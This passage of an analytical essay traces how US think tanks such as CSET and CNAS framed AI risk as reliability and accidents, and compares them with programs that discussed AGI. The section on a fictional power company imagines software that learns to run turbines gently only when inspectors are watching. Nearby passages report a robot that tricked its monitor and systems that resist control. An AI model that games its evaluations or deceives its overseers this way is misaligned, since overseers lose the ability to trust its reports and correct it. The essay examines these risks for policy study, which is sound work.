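Mentioning AGI might have added another dispute. Toner said in the same interview that governments had very little agreement on what AGI is, whether anyone could build it soon, and whether that would be good or bad. A policy based on the danger of AGI would have required officials to settle those questions first.

The goals also conflict whatever anyone says about AGI. Selling chips to China keeps its companies dependent on American suppliers but gives them computing power. Refusing to sell denies them that power but gives Chinese chipmakers a captive market. The 2025 case for sales closely resembles Khan and Flynn's 2020 argument that commercial exports should continue so that Chinese fabs would not take over the business. But they set two conditions, that the allies firmly deny China chipmaking equipment and that the Chinese military get no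 chips. If officials allow sales of both chips and equipment, China can use the chips while it builds its own fabs, so its dependence doesn't last.

### Whether the controls fed the rivalry

Open Philanthropy had worried that talk of powerful AI might start a race, but CSET, its largest AI grantee, was recommending ways to hold back China, the other main competitor. Wiblin told Toner he thought that denying China chips and the machines to make them was a fairly hostile act that would leave it feeling vulnerable.

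She replied that the equipment controls and the chip controls had different effects. She said that China had assumed since at least 2015 that the United States would try to cut it off and that it needed its own suppliers, and that American action against the Chinese companies ZTE and Huawei during the first Trump administration had confirmed this belief. She therefore thought the equipment controls had probably added little to the hostility. She was less sure about the chip controls and accepted that they had some effect, but she said China's initial reaction had not been very retaliatory.

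The evidence on China's plans supports Toner's reply on equipment. Khan and Flynn reported that China's government planned to spend $150 billion on chips over ten years and wanted independence from foreign suppliers by 2030, goals it had adopted before CSET existed. Her reply is weaker on chips, as she partly admitted. A government that expects hostility may still respond when it arrives, and a mild response in the first months is weak evidence about the following years. Toner described "a little bit of back and forth" in those years.

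Khan had warned that China could retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths and gallium, which chipmakers use. He advised governments to reduce this risk by using controls only for security and human rights, not for economic rivalry. He also suggested that the United States offer to drop the stricter controls if China ended its chip subsidies. Sacks's goal of a larger market share is the kind of economic motive that Khan had warned against.

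CSET's papers did not address whether slowing China would make AI development safer overall. As with immigration, a wider American lead could help safety, but it might also convince China that it had to catch up no matter what. Muehlhauser's uncertainty about whether a policy would help or harm applies here too, and the equipment controls were among the policies most likely to make a real difference. In her 2025 interview, Toner called the case for them "really solid" and named strategic advantage for the United States and its allies as the benefit.

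## AI safety recast as reliability and accidents

CSET's chip papers presented AI as something a rival might get too much of. Other papers, from CSET and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), warned defense officials about the danger of AI failing the people using it. They described this danger as accidents, poor testing and unreliable parts, which the Pentagon had dealt with in aircraft and missiles for decades.

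### Superiority and accidents

Richard Danzig made the best-known version of the argument in CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018), which Open Philanthropy endorsed on its CSET grant page. He accepted that the US military had good reason to want better technology than its rivals, since superiority helps deter attacks. But deterrence only affects people who are deciding whether to attack, so it does not prevent coding errors.

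Danzig also argued that the pursuit of superiority makes accidents more likely. When one country develops a new technology, others almost always get it soon after, and he expected many of them to spend less on safety than the United States. The systems then multiply and interact, and a computer virus that one country releases by accident can harm all the others. He based this on experience with nuclear weapons, aviation and computer networks, and concluded that "the American national security establishment will lose control of what it creates".

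When Danzig wrote about losing control, he meant accidents, sabotage and emergent effects. Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI pursue the goals people intend, usually mean something worse, that nobody can correct or stop a capable system. An official could agree with Danzig's whole summary without thinking of that second meaning.

The Pentagon usually reassured people that a "human in the loop" would make the final decision to use a weapon. Danzig thought this safeguard was of "little and declining benefit". *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI* (2018), a Breaking Defense article based on an interview with him, explained why. Missile crews see a screen that computers have filled in, not the enemy's missiles themselves, so their judgment isn't an independent check on the computers. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery's computer mistook a British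 jet for an enemy, the operators did not override it in time, and both crewmen died. The Army then ordered the batteries off automatic mode, but one unit misunderstood an order and switched automatic mode back on, killing a US Navy pilot.

Danzig told Breaking Defense that "error is as important as malevolence", and the article treated Skynet as an extreme case. But he also said that nuclear weapons had been easy to control by comparison, because they can't think for themselves, copy themselves or change their own controlling code. Asking what a weapon with all three abilities might do would have come close to discussing AGI.

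He wanted the armed forces to plan for accidents as seriously as for attacks, and to design systems that could recover from failure. He also wanted the United States to work with its opponents on accident reporting, shared controls and treaties. His report reproduced a checklist that Jason Matheny used at IARPA before approving new research. One question on it was, "If the technology is leaked, stolen, or copied, would we regret having developed it?" The question is close to Muehlhauser's idea of sign uncertainty, and Matheny was asking it inside government before CSET existed.

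The weakness of Danzig's case, which he admitted, is that nobody can reliably estimate these risks. Officials who want a faster weapon can say how much faster it will be, but those who want to delay it for safety can only point to history.

### Races to deploy

Paul Scharre, who directed CNAS's technology and national security program, hosted the launch of Danzig's report in June 2018. CNAS also listed speakers from IARPA and from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In spring 2019, Scharre developed the point about competition in *Killer Apps*, a Foreign Affairs article, where he argued that the real danger for each country was that everyone would believe in a race and rush to deploy unsafe systems, not that it would fall behind in AI.

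Suppose two armed forces each have a targeting system that needs two more years of testing. If both wait, both get a system that works. But if each thinks the other is about to deploy, each has a reason to skip the tests, even if the rival's program is in trouble. There was plenty to encourage this belief, since at least two dozen countries had published national AI plans by July 2019, according to Scharre (2019) in *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*.

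In Foreign Policy (2018), Scharre had given an example of what might go wrong. Stock-trading algorithms that act in microseconds have caused "flash crashes", in which prices collapse within minutes. Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which halt trading when a price moves too fast. Scharre pointed out that battlefields have no circuit breakers, so two automated forces could start a "flash war" before their commanders understood what was happening. At a March event held by CNAS (2021), Helen Toner described the same pressure to fight at "machine speed".

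He proposed building safety into systems from the start and cooperating with other countries to reduce risk. A Taiwanese defense journal summarized these proposals in *人工智慧軍備競賽危機* (2019), its translation of the *Foreign Affairs* article.

Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy had also warned about a race, but over far more powerful AI. Scharre's argument relied only on drones and radar. Both men would want rival governments to talk to each other and finish their tests. Scharre gave officials a reason to do so that didn't depend on any forecast about AGI, but he also assured them that there was "no need to fear a robot uprising", one of the outcomes Dewey's foundation worried about.

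In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Scharre denied that an AI arms race was under way. He still listed "losing human control" among the risks of military competition, along with faster warfare and less thorough testing. In an article about armed forces, the phrase most naturally refers to commanders handing too many decisions to machines.

### How reliable is reliable enough

Matheny had told Georgetown that people should worry most about how brittle AI was. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown's School of Foreign Service, where CSET is based, examined brittleness in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020). Calling a system brittle implies that it works well in the conditions its designers planned for and breaks outside them, and Lohn doubted both claims.

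He began with the failure rates that industries tolerate. The most critical aircraft software may fail no more than about once in a billion hours, while the least demanding level allows one failure in a thousand hours. The best image classifiers of 2020 chose the right label on the first try a little under 90 percent of the time, and the right label was among their top five guesses well over 90 percent of the time.

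A camera that classifies ten images a second handles 36,000 an hour. To fail only once in a thousand hours, it would need an accuracy of about 0.99999997, or one mistake in 36 million images. At a 2 percent error rate, it would make 720 mistakes an hour. Lohn concluded that AI had a reliability problem even in familiar conditions.

He didn't claim that every part of a system has to meet the standard alone. Engineers can add a second, independent sensor, let a person take over, or keep a self-driving car to dry, sunny places. But nobody can take over when a car has no steering wheel or a military system has lost contact with its operators.

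To test the other half of the claim, Lohn damaged 1,000 images in ten ways, such as blurring them, darkening them or covering parts of them, each at ten levels of severity. He then ran five standard neural networks on them. Accuracy mostly declined gradually instead of collapsing. All five performed worse with many small blocked patches, like falling snow, than with one large patch covering the same area.

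Speech recognition followed a similar pattern. Lohn used published results for a system called Deep Speech 2. On one set of clear readings, it got 3.1 percent of words wrong, compared with 5.0 percent for people. On real recordings with background noise, it got 21.6 percent wrong, compared with 11.8 percent for people. The system lost more accuracy than people did, but neither became useless.

These tests are mild. Lohn did not measure how people did on the damaged images, and he set deliberate attacks aside, observing that nobody calls cars brittle because a vandal can drain the brake fluid. Recognizing a tank in a blurred photograph is also a different problem from recognizing a kind of vehicle that was never in the training data. He recommended that certifiers estimate how often a system will meet unfamiliar conditions, sort those conditions by how far they depart from the training data,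 and set an acceptable failure rate for each level. CSET's *Why Improving AI Reliability Metrics May Not Lead to Reliability* later proposed five measures along these lines, including one for data that differ slightly from the training data.

Lohn thanked Open Philanthropy for its interest in the topic. Muehlhauser listed Lohn's paper and another from 2020, by Michèle Flournoy and co-authors, as work the foundation had funded to improve assurance. Flournoy had been the Pentagon's policy chief and co-founded CNAS. Muehlhauser described both papers as analyses of how well people could vouch for deep learning systems and how they could do so better.

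Demonstrating a failure rate of one in a billion hours by testing alone takes at least about a billion hours without a failure, which is around 114,000 years for one machine or 114 years for a thousand machines running day and night. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, written for a DARPA program, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) concluded that testing is not enough for very high confidence. People also have to understand thoroughly how the system works inside, which nobody could do with modern neural networks.

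### CSET's three kinds of failure

CSET's main work on safety was a series of short briefs called *Key Concepts in AI Safety*. In the overview, CSET warned that machine learning came without the guarantees that engineers can give for an aircraft, and sorted the problems into three categories. Robustness means staying within safe limits in unfamiliar settings, specification means making a system's behavior match its designer's intentions, and assurance means that people can analyze and understand the system.

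Arnold and Toner turned these categories into a policy brief, *AI Accidents* (2021). They argued that modern AI is powerful but fragile, and that accidents will get worse as governments and companies put it into power plants, hospitals and weapons. Most of their evidence came from invented scenarios, many based on real incidents. They also listed actual incidents, such as wrongful arrests after police face recognition picked out the wrong person.

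They expected accidents to be worse where systems were complex, acted too fast for people to intervene, or ran as many copies with the same flaw. They thought competitive pressure also raised the risk. Their example was the Boeing 737 MAX, which doesn't use machine learning. Boeing developed it in a hurry to compete with Airbus, and two of the planes crashed. In a note, they quoted Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, who had wondered how the United States should respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" that make decisions faster but badly.

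Arnold and Toner made four recommendations:

- The government should help companies share information about AI accidents and near misses, as aviation does, perhaps by protecting confidential details or requiring reports of some incidents.
- It should pay for safety research, which received almost none of the billions that government and industry spent on AI.
- Congress should fund a national testbed, a platform on which anyone could stress-test an AI system.
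- The United States should work with allies on preventing accidents, and possibly with China, which faced the same risks.

The three-category scheme came from the safety team at the AGI developer DeepMind, which Arnold and Toner credited in their acknowledgments. They and Lohn also cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper whose authors included Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, the three advisers on Karnofsky's forecast of transformative AI. CSET's reliability vocabulary therefore came partly from people who were thinking about much more powerful systems.

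### One power company, two accounts

Arnold and Toner invented a power company called Enercorp, which uses software trained on years of market data to start and stop its plants according to expected profit. In their scenario, an engineer at the regional grid operator accidentally puts simulated data into a public feed. The data show a huge oversupply of electricity, so the software shuts down several large plants within seconds, and the whole region loses power.

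This is a failure of robustness. A reliability engineer would attribute it to the unfamiliar input and look for ways to catch such inputs. Enercorp does this by adding a filter for obviously false data.

A year later, electricity prices soar during a record heat wave. The new version of the software rapidly shifts production between plants to profit from small differences in price. Its data are accurate, but its objective doesn't include wear on the turbines. In the fifth week, dozens of turbines fail, and the grid goes down again.

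A tester following Lohn's advice might have caught this by noticing that the training data included no such heat wave. The filter could not have caught it, because nothing was wrong with the data. Arnold and Toner classed it as a specification failure, in which the software pursued the objective Enercorp gave it but that objective was wrong. Better software with the same objective might have made even more profit and broken the turbines sooner.

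An alignment researcher would start from this second blackout and ask what happens as the software becomes more capable. Suppose Enercorp has inspectors score each plant on its treatment of the turbines, and trains the next version to earn high scores. Software that can predict when inspectors will look could earn the same scores by running the turbines gently only at those times. It would pass every inspection, and adding more inspections of the same kind would not reveal the problem. The software might later fail in ordinary weather and at ordinary prices, when the only difference from an inspection was that nobody was checking.

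The reliability account can treat deception as one more unfamiliar condition, but it gives testers little reason to look for it. It also relies on backups, which work because independent systems seldom make the same mistake at the same time. Two copies of software that had learned the same deception would fail together. The remaining option is to look inside the software, which Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, presented as a route to assurance that could be justified without mentioning deception.

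Arnold and Toner reported that a robot in a laboratory had learned to trick its human monitor into thinking it was succeeding at its task. This was their example of reward hacking, in which a system meets its exact objective in a way that defeats the objective's purpose. They also described a fictional chip factory whose software is told to minimize unplanned outages on the packaging line. The software destroys the machines that make the chips, so that there is nothing left to package.

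### What the accident papers left out

Testing, evaluation and accident reporting suit concerns about both AGI and ordinary reliability. Someone worried about AGI would want a national testbed and a record of failures at least as much as a hospital regulator would. A database limited to accidents would miss a system that misled its testers in a laboratory without harming anyone, but Arnold and Toner had also asked for reports of near misses.

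The brief also deserves credit for mentioning loss of control in the stronger sense, in which a system "might actively resist being controlled", either by design or through a strategy it had learned in training. In the much tamer scenario that follows, faulty wiring makes an autopilot bank hard, and a stabilizing feature weakens the pilots' attempts to correct it until the plane crashes. Engineers had added that feature deliberately, so it illustrates resistance by design. No scenario in the brief covers resistance learned in training.

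Arnold and Toner said they stayed close to the present because all their scenarios used technology that existed or probably soon would. That is a sensible rule for a brief meant to persuade Congress, and it doesn't suggest that they were hiding anything. They opened by saying that the world was on the threshold of "a new industrial revolution", the scale of change in Open Philanthropy's definition of transformative AI. But they expected that revolution to be slow, like the spread of electric light, which took 45 years from Edison's patent to reach half of American homes.

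Neither Arnold and Toner nor Lohn discussed AI that speeds up AI research, although the White House had described that possibility in 2016. The omission matters because their remedies take time. An agency has to collect reports, learn from them and write standards while the systems are still in use. Arnold and Toner worried that systems would stay in use too long, and that models from 2020 might still be running decades later, as programs in the 1960 language COBOL are. If AI improved itself quickly, agencies would have the opposite problem, because their standards would describe systems nobody used any more.

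CSET's work came closer to alignment over the following months. Its December 2021 brief on specification explained how hard it is to express what designers want in precise mathematical language. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, covered robustness, interpretability and reward learning, in which a system works out what people want instead of following a fixed objective. Alignment researchers also read this kind of work, and the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly summary of research in their field, covered Lohn's paper.

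The two accounts of AI safety still haven't merged. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) found no agreement on which research topics belong to the field. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) treats the accounts as rival outlooks. In one, AI is a "normal technology" whose main risks include brittle systems and people who trust them too much. In the other, AI systems become increasingly autonomous and could escape control.

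CNAS, which had published Danzig's report, was openly discussing the second outlook by December 2025. In a commentary that month, CNAS (2025) acknowledged that no one knows how to define AGI, whether it is possible, or whether people could control it, but still urged policymakers to take precautions against the worst outcomes.

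## Programs of the same years that did use the term

In 2018, Allan Dafoe, the director of GovAI at Oxford, published a research agenda that counted human extinction among the risks of advanced AI. Three years later, Arnold and Toner of CSET used a fictional power company to explain AI accidents. Open Philanthropy funded both GovAI and CSET. In 2021, the British government mentioned AGI in its national AI strategy. The same year, an American commission that included CSET's Jason Matheny published a 16-chapter report on AI with no chapter on AGI. If using the term made people less likely to be heard, a comparison of these cases should show some sign of it.

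### Oxford's research agenda

Dafoe (2018) wrote *AI Governance* for "scholars, policymakers, and philanthropists who prioritize addressing extreme stakes". He thought AI was likely to outperform people at most important tasks within the century. For nearer dates he relied on a survey of AI researchers, in which the median respondent saw about a 10 percent chance that AI would be better than all humans at all tasks within a decade, and a 25 percent chance within two. Dafoe used these numbers to support a weaker claim, that AI might by then radically change people's welfare, wealth or power. The numbers were probably too low for that claim, because AI could cause such changes well before it was better than all humans at all tasks. He warned that the respondents were not expert forecasters and that nobody knew how well they put numbers on their beliefs.

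Dafoe based his case on a scenario rather than on the survey. He asked readers to suppose that in a year's time a leading lab decides that a big push, lasting 6 to 24 months, would probably give it superhuman abilities in fields such as cyber operations, persuasion, military strategy or AI research. Nobody would know which ability would arrive first, how several modest ones might combine, or how to build the systems safely. He defined AI governance as preparing for that situation and for the other high-stakes effects of advanced AI.

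A scenario like this lets a writer discuss AGI without saying when it will come. In a report on American competition with China, CNAS (2026) likewise assumed a world where AGI exists or is imminent, and declined to judge whether it would emerge. Defense analysts play out wars they don't expect, so a Washington think tank could have offered officials a similar exercise in 2019. It would not have needed a credible forecast, the lack of which had troubled Karnofsky.

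Dafoe listed four ways that advanced AI could lead to catastrophe. Rulers might use surveillance and autonomous weapons to make a dictatorship almost impossible to remove. Great powers might fight, either to stop a rival from getting ahead or because machines escalated a crisis faster than people could manage. Broadly superhuman systems might not share human values. Competition might lead groups to gradually give up what people care about to keep pace with one another.

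Dafoe also wrote that "even the mere perception" by governments and publics of AI's military potential could set off a massively funded race. In Dewey's version, this worry came closest to justifying silence, but Dafoe published it in a document anyone could download. He treated the problem as a research question, asking how people could communicate the dangers of a race and make them understood.

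Despite this frankness, Dafoe rarely relied on the term AGI. He preferred "advanced AI", which he defined in a footnote as systems far more capable and dangerous than those of 2018, whether or not they were general. He also broadened Open Philanthropy's idea of transformative AI to include radical changes smaller than the Industrial Revolution. In another footnote, he explained that a wider definition would let his field join the broader conversation about AI, most of which concerned lesser effects, but might also "take our eyes off the most important impacts".

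I have found no clearer statement from those years of the bargain CSET was making.

 CSET joined the broader conversation almost completely, and its papers on workers and chips show what Dafoe feared losing.

Several people contributed to both. Dafoe thanked Helen Toner, Remco Zwetsloot, Rox Heston and Carrick Flynn for comments and related work. About a year later, Zwetsloot and Heston were writing CSET's agenda on the AI workforce, which doesn't mention AGI, and Flynn later wrote with Khan about chipmaking equipment. This doesn't prove that they agreed with Dafoe, but they had certainly met the idea of AGI, so ignorance can't explain why it is missing from their CSET papers.

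Dafoe's openness did not exclude him from respectable institutions. In 80,000 Hours' *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, he said his Oxford institute had long thought about superintelligence and that almost a dozen people were now working on governance. GovAI's 2018 annual report thanked the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, along with Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute. Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation hosted him for a talk, and its announcement, *Governing the AI Revolution*, warned of an "unknown, but plausibly impending, deadline".

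Dafoe expected resistance. He began *Governing the AI Revolution*, a set of slides for machine learning researchers, by describing the common misunderstanding that anyone who pays attention to a technology's risks must think the risks are probable or the technology is harmful overall.

None of these audiences had to act on what he told them. He warned readers of the agenda not to expect strong advice about which work to prioritize, and he gave officials no proposals for legislation. The agenda would probably have had little effect on legislation whatever vocabulary he had used.

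### A wider audience and a shorter horizon

Dafoe had already co-authored a more cautious report. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), published that February, covered only AI that already existed or was plausible within five years. Its 26 authors included Toner, then at Open Philanthropy; Paul Scharre of CNAS; and three people from OpenAI. The report grew out of a workshop at Oxford a year earlier, attended by experts on AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism.

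They expected AI to make familiar attacks cheaper, letting more people carry them out against more targets. An attacker who wrote each convincing fraudulent email by hand could automate the work. They also described fake propaganda videos and swarms of thousands of tiny drones, too many for people to steer individually.

Brundage and colleagues cited a survey in which most researchers thought AI would more likely than not exceed human ability at every task surveyed within fifty years. Dafoe would later use the same survey in his introduction, but Brundage and colleagues placed the consequences "outside the primary scope" of their work. They also left out races in which competing groups neglect safety, although they called such threats "real, important, and urgent".

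They returned to the longer term only in the conclusion. They imagined highly capable systems with a "just add your own goals" property, which someone with little expertise could use for destructive purposes, and wrote that preparation had to begin today. The executive summary doesn't mention this, so a busy official would probably have missed it.

In the 2019 interview by Wiblin and Harris, Toner recalled that some participants had asked whether to cover AI with bad consequences or only illegal uses. The group chose "malicious use" because it wanted a report that "basically everyone can get behind", with clear villains. As she remembered it, this choice excluded surveillance. By 2019 she had seen how the Chinese government used AI in its surveillance of Muslims in Xinjiang, and she thought it would be much harder to draw the line so neatly.

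Her memory doesn't quite match the published text, which discusses surveillance under political security and remarks that the concern is greatest in authoritarian states. Still, she took part, and she says the group chose its framing partly to win agreement. She didn't say the same of the five-year limit or mention AGI in that passage. The group may have left AGI out to keep everyone's agreement, but the workshop was full of drone and cybersecurity specialists, who may also have had little to say about it.

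The publicity used a looser time limit. The University of Cambridge quoted one author, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, as saying that he and his co-authors had imagined the next "five to ten years". He added that hype about AI had exceeded the facts for decades but no longer did.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* suggested that researchers explore some measures that would suit AGI at least as well as email fraud. These included assessing risks before publishing research in sensitive areas, giving outsiders access to a system through a central provider, and monitoring resources relevant to AI. People could adopt such ideas without using the term AGI. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, and in 2021 Khan proposed monitoring sales of advanced chips. Both resemble the report's suggestions, though the resemblance doesn't show where OpenAI or Khan got the ideas.

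### One sentence in Britain

In its *National AI Strategy*, published in September 2021, the UK government said it took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence". The sentence comes near the end of a plan to make Britain a "global AI superpower" with the most pro-innovation regulation in the world, and the next sentence is about deepfakes and attacks on infrastructure.

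The accompanying promises were modest. Within six months the government would set up ways to look ahead for AI safety problems. Over a year or more it would work with defense officials and leading researchers to learn how public bodies could reduce catastrophic risks. The Office for AI, the unit responsible for the strategy, would coordinate the assessment of long-term risks, and the government would track AI progress more precisely.

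The White House had recommended similar monitoring in 2016 but concluded that fears about superintelligence should hardly affect current policy. The British were no more specific about what to do, but their ministers were willing to express a different attitude in print.

The UK Government also promised visa routes for AI specialists, a review of semiconductor supply chains, and a plan for an industry that checks whether AI systems are trustworthy. CSET was working on all of these subjects. Ministers could evidently mention AGI and still write about ordinary policy, where their commitments were more concrete.

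It is not clear who asked for the sentence. The government gave its AI Council, a group of outside experts, most of the credit for the strategy's evidence. The Council's January 2021 roadmap made 16 recommendations, and ministers had already said that it echoed the committee's message in the UK Government's *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The Council also surveyed people in the field with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI.

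Two groups concerned with extreme risks could plausibly have had a role in the strategy. One is Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, where four of the malicious use report's co-authors worked. The other is the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank set up to advise the British government on such risks. The government named neither when it thanked contributors in the strategy's introduction. Their interest in the subject makes a role fairly likely but doesn't show that they had one.

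Britain also had its own AGI developer, the London company DeepMind, which ministers boasted of in the same sentence as Alan Turing. It would have been awkward to praise the company's discoveries while treating its stated goal as science fiction.

The white paper on regulation, due in early 2022, appeared in March 2023, after ChatGPT. That November Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park, and announced an AI Safety Institute to test advanced systems. ChatGPT had changed the priorities of both the British and American governments. The United States announced its own safety institute the same week, although it had no national strategy containing a sentence like Britain's of 2021. That sentence probably gave British officials a head start at most.

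### The American commission

Congress gave NSCAI, the commission that later cited CSET's figures on AI workers, a mandate broad enough to allow discussion of AGI. The mandate's legal definition of AI included systems "designed to think or act like a human".

NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (January 2021) had 16 chapters, on subjects including autonomous weapons, skilled workers, microelectronics and justified confidence in AI systems. The commissioners said their assessment rested on a "realistic understanding of AI's current state of development" and a projection of how it would evolve. They called some current systems "narrow and brittle", much as Matheny had at Georgetown.

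In the final version, NSCAI covered general AI briefly in the introductory chapter, *Artificial Intelligence in Context*. The chapter lists five frontiers of research, the last of which is "Toward More General Artificial Intelligence". The commissioners wrote that AI had so far shown "narrow and deep competencies", which differed fundamentally from human abilities.

On the same page, the commissioners admitted that forecasting AI was difficult. They wrote that five years earlier, few people would have predicted systems that could produce text almost indistinguishable from human prose, citing the paper that introduced GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. That surprise was a good reason to ask what another five years might bring, but the commissioners instead looked forward to better translation of obscure languages and drones that would help emergency crews.

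The commission's draft compared the moment to 1901, when Thomas Edison tried to predict what electricity would do to the world. NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary* kept the quotation from Edison but called AI "not even comparable to a general-purpose technology like electricity". Toner had used the comparison with electricity in 2019 to calm officials. The commission gave AGI very little space but made larger claims for AI than she had, so officials did not need the term to believe that AI would be enormously important.

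Nobody has shown that Matheny kept AGI out of the text. He was one of 15 commissioners, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the commission. Commissions that report on behalf of all their members tend to avoid subjects the members disagree about.

Schmidt later founded the Special Competitive Studies Project to carry on the commission's work. By January 2025 it was using the term. Its memo to the president, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025), set out ways to win the "AGI competition" with China, including large government-backed programs modeled on the Manhattan Project.

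This is close to what Dewey feared in 2017. People who already saw AI as a contest with China heard about AGI and treated it as the prize. The memo is only one document, from a different period, but it makes me doubt that a chapter on AGI in 2021 would have made the commission more cautious.

### Principles and a charter

An early definition of AGI appeared in 1997 in a discussion of international security, according to *AGI*, a summary by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. The definition covered systems usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence.

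Twenty years later, people outside government were making commitments based on the idea. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, gathered AI researchers at Asilomar in California, where they agreed on 23 principles. One was to avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI, and another was that superintelligence should serve widely shared ethical ideals. In 2018 California's legislature passed a nonbinding resolution supporting the principles. In April of that year OpenAI published its Charter, which defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI the next year.

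OpenAI was recruiting staff and investors, who are likely to be attracted by an ambitious goal. The Future of Life Institute wanted signatures, which took researchers little effort to give. Neither depended on regular contact with congressional aides. The institute did eventually bring the subject to Washington, holding a forum with the Federation of American Scientists in the US Capitol in September 2025 on the security implications of advanced AI, including AGI, according to the federation's *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026).

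### Whether the term cost anything

| Work | Main audience | Host | Funding | Place of AGI | Known effect on policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET's papers | American officials | Georgetown University | Mostly Open Philanthropy | Seldom mentioned | Supplied figures to the commission |
| Dafoe | Researchers, policymakers and philanthropists focused on extreme risks | Oxford University | Open Philanthropy and others, through GovAI | Central, mostly as "advanced AI" | None known |
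| Brundage and colleagues | Policymakers and AI researchers | Oxford, Cambridge and partners | Future of Life Institute, in part | Outside the main scope | Similar measures later, with no proven link |
| UK Government | Parliament, businesses and the public | The government itself | Public money | One sentence, with a few commitments | Promises to assess and monitor risks |
| NSCAI | Congress and the president | Independent federal commission | Public money | One of five research frontiers | Proposals on workers and chips |

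None of these groups suffered an obvious penalty for mentioning AGI, but the people who wrote about it most openly were the furthest from officials' daily work. The table cannot show whether Dafoe lost influence with officials because of his subject or never sought much of it.

The programs covered here do not include a Washington think tank that briefed congressional staff on AGI in 2019 and kept doing so. Such a think tank's record could be compared with CSET's. Any access lost by using the term would also be hard to detect, since congressional aides don't publish their decisions to dismiss a visitor as a crank.

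The cases also aren't independent, because their funders overlapped. Muehlhauser explained that Open Philanthropy wanted advice for governments from CSET and research from GovAI. The Future of Life Institute supported both GovAI and the malicious use report. CSET may have been able to leave AGI out of its work because its funder was paying others to study it. If so, the Oxford program's survival is weak evidence of what would have happened if CSET had adopted its language.

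The programs also differed greatly in size. Differences in their influence on policy could easily come from money, location or staff with government careers, so five cases can't isolate the effect of using the term.

Britain's strategy is the best evidence that a serious policy document could mention AGI before ChatGPT without embarrassment. It is weaker evidence about what a think tank could do, because officials have to work on a government strategy even if ministers put an odd sentence in it, whereas a new center at Georgetown depended on officials choosing to read its work.

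## Fellowships, government posts and the charge of a hidden agenda

In 2022 Open Philanthropy began funding fellowships that placed people in government offices. By then some of CSET's staff had also taken jobs in the Biden administration. Politico reported on the fellowships in October 2023, and critics have since accused the foundation and the programs it funded of pursuing a hidden agenda.

### Paying for a year in Washington

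Open Philanthropy opened applications for its Technology Policy Fellowship in 2021. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) already placed scientists in government, and a program called TechCongress did the same for technologists. Open Philanthropy did not expect much trouble finding hosts because, by its account, 100 offices had wanted one of the AAAS's 30 congressional fellows in 2019.

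If the foundation selected a machine learning researcher who applied for the congressional track by the September 2021 deadline, she would move to Washington in January for three weeks of full-time training, then spend three weeks looking for a place with a member or a committee. The foundation would introduce her to hiring managers and coach her for interviews, but she would have to leave the program if no office took her. The program would pay for her to work full-time in an office for a year, possibly two. She could research technology issues, draft legislation and prepare her boss for hearings, and the office could hire her when the funding ended.

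All 15 fellows in the first cohort found a host. According to Open Philanthropy, the cohort cost $2,869,940, or about $191,000 per fellow, including training and administration. Ten went to think tanks and other nonprofits, among them the Brookings Institution, the Carnegie Endowment and CSET. Three joined federal agencies, including the Pentagon's policy office, and two went to the Senate. At least one of the five in government, at the health department, was probably working on pandemics rather than AI.

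Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship* advertised a second round for 2023, with $105,000 a year for most fellows and $70,000 for junior ones. The foundation has since closed the program. It also paid Georgetown $246,564 in December 2021 and $239,061 the next year for a separate fellowship on AI and cybersecurity policy, according to its *Georgetown University — Policy Fellowship (2021)*.

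The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit set up around 2022, runs much the same kind of fellowship. Remco Zwetsloot, who had led CSET's research on AI talent, co-founded it, and its senior director for programs had also worked at CSET. Open Philanthropy gave Horizon $2.9 million in seed money, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave another $11.8 million in 2023. The couple are also Open Philanthropy's main donors.

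By the time of the Examiner's article, Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, along with others at the White House, the Defense and Commerce departments, RAND and the conservative Heritage Foundation. By 2025 it was advertising more than 85 fellows and alumni. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which argues for donating to Horizon, reports that everyone who had finished the fellowship had stayed in policy or public service. Founders Pledge has reason to pick flattering numbers, but the Examiner, which did not support Horizon, also reported that many fellows got full-time offers from their hosts or elsewhere in government.

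### What applicants and host offices could read

Open Philanthropy described its fellowship differently in two places. The first was the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people in the movement. In *Apply to the new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship*, the foundation wrote that it wanted to grow the community of people working where US policy overlapped with its "longtermism-motivated work". Longtermism is the view that improving the distant future is one of the most important things people can do now. Besides the right level of seniority, the foundation listed three things it would look for, starting with "sufficient alignment with Open Phil's longtermist interests and priorities". The application form asked people to explain how their plans fitted the foundation's goals.

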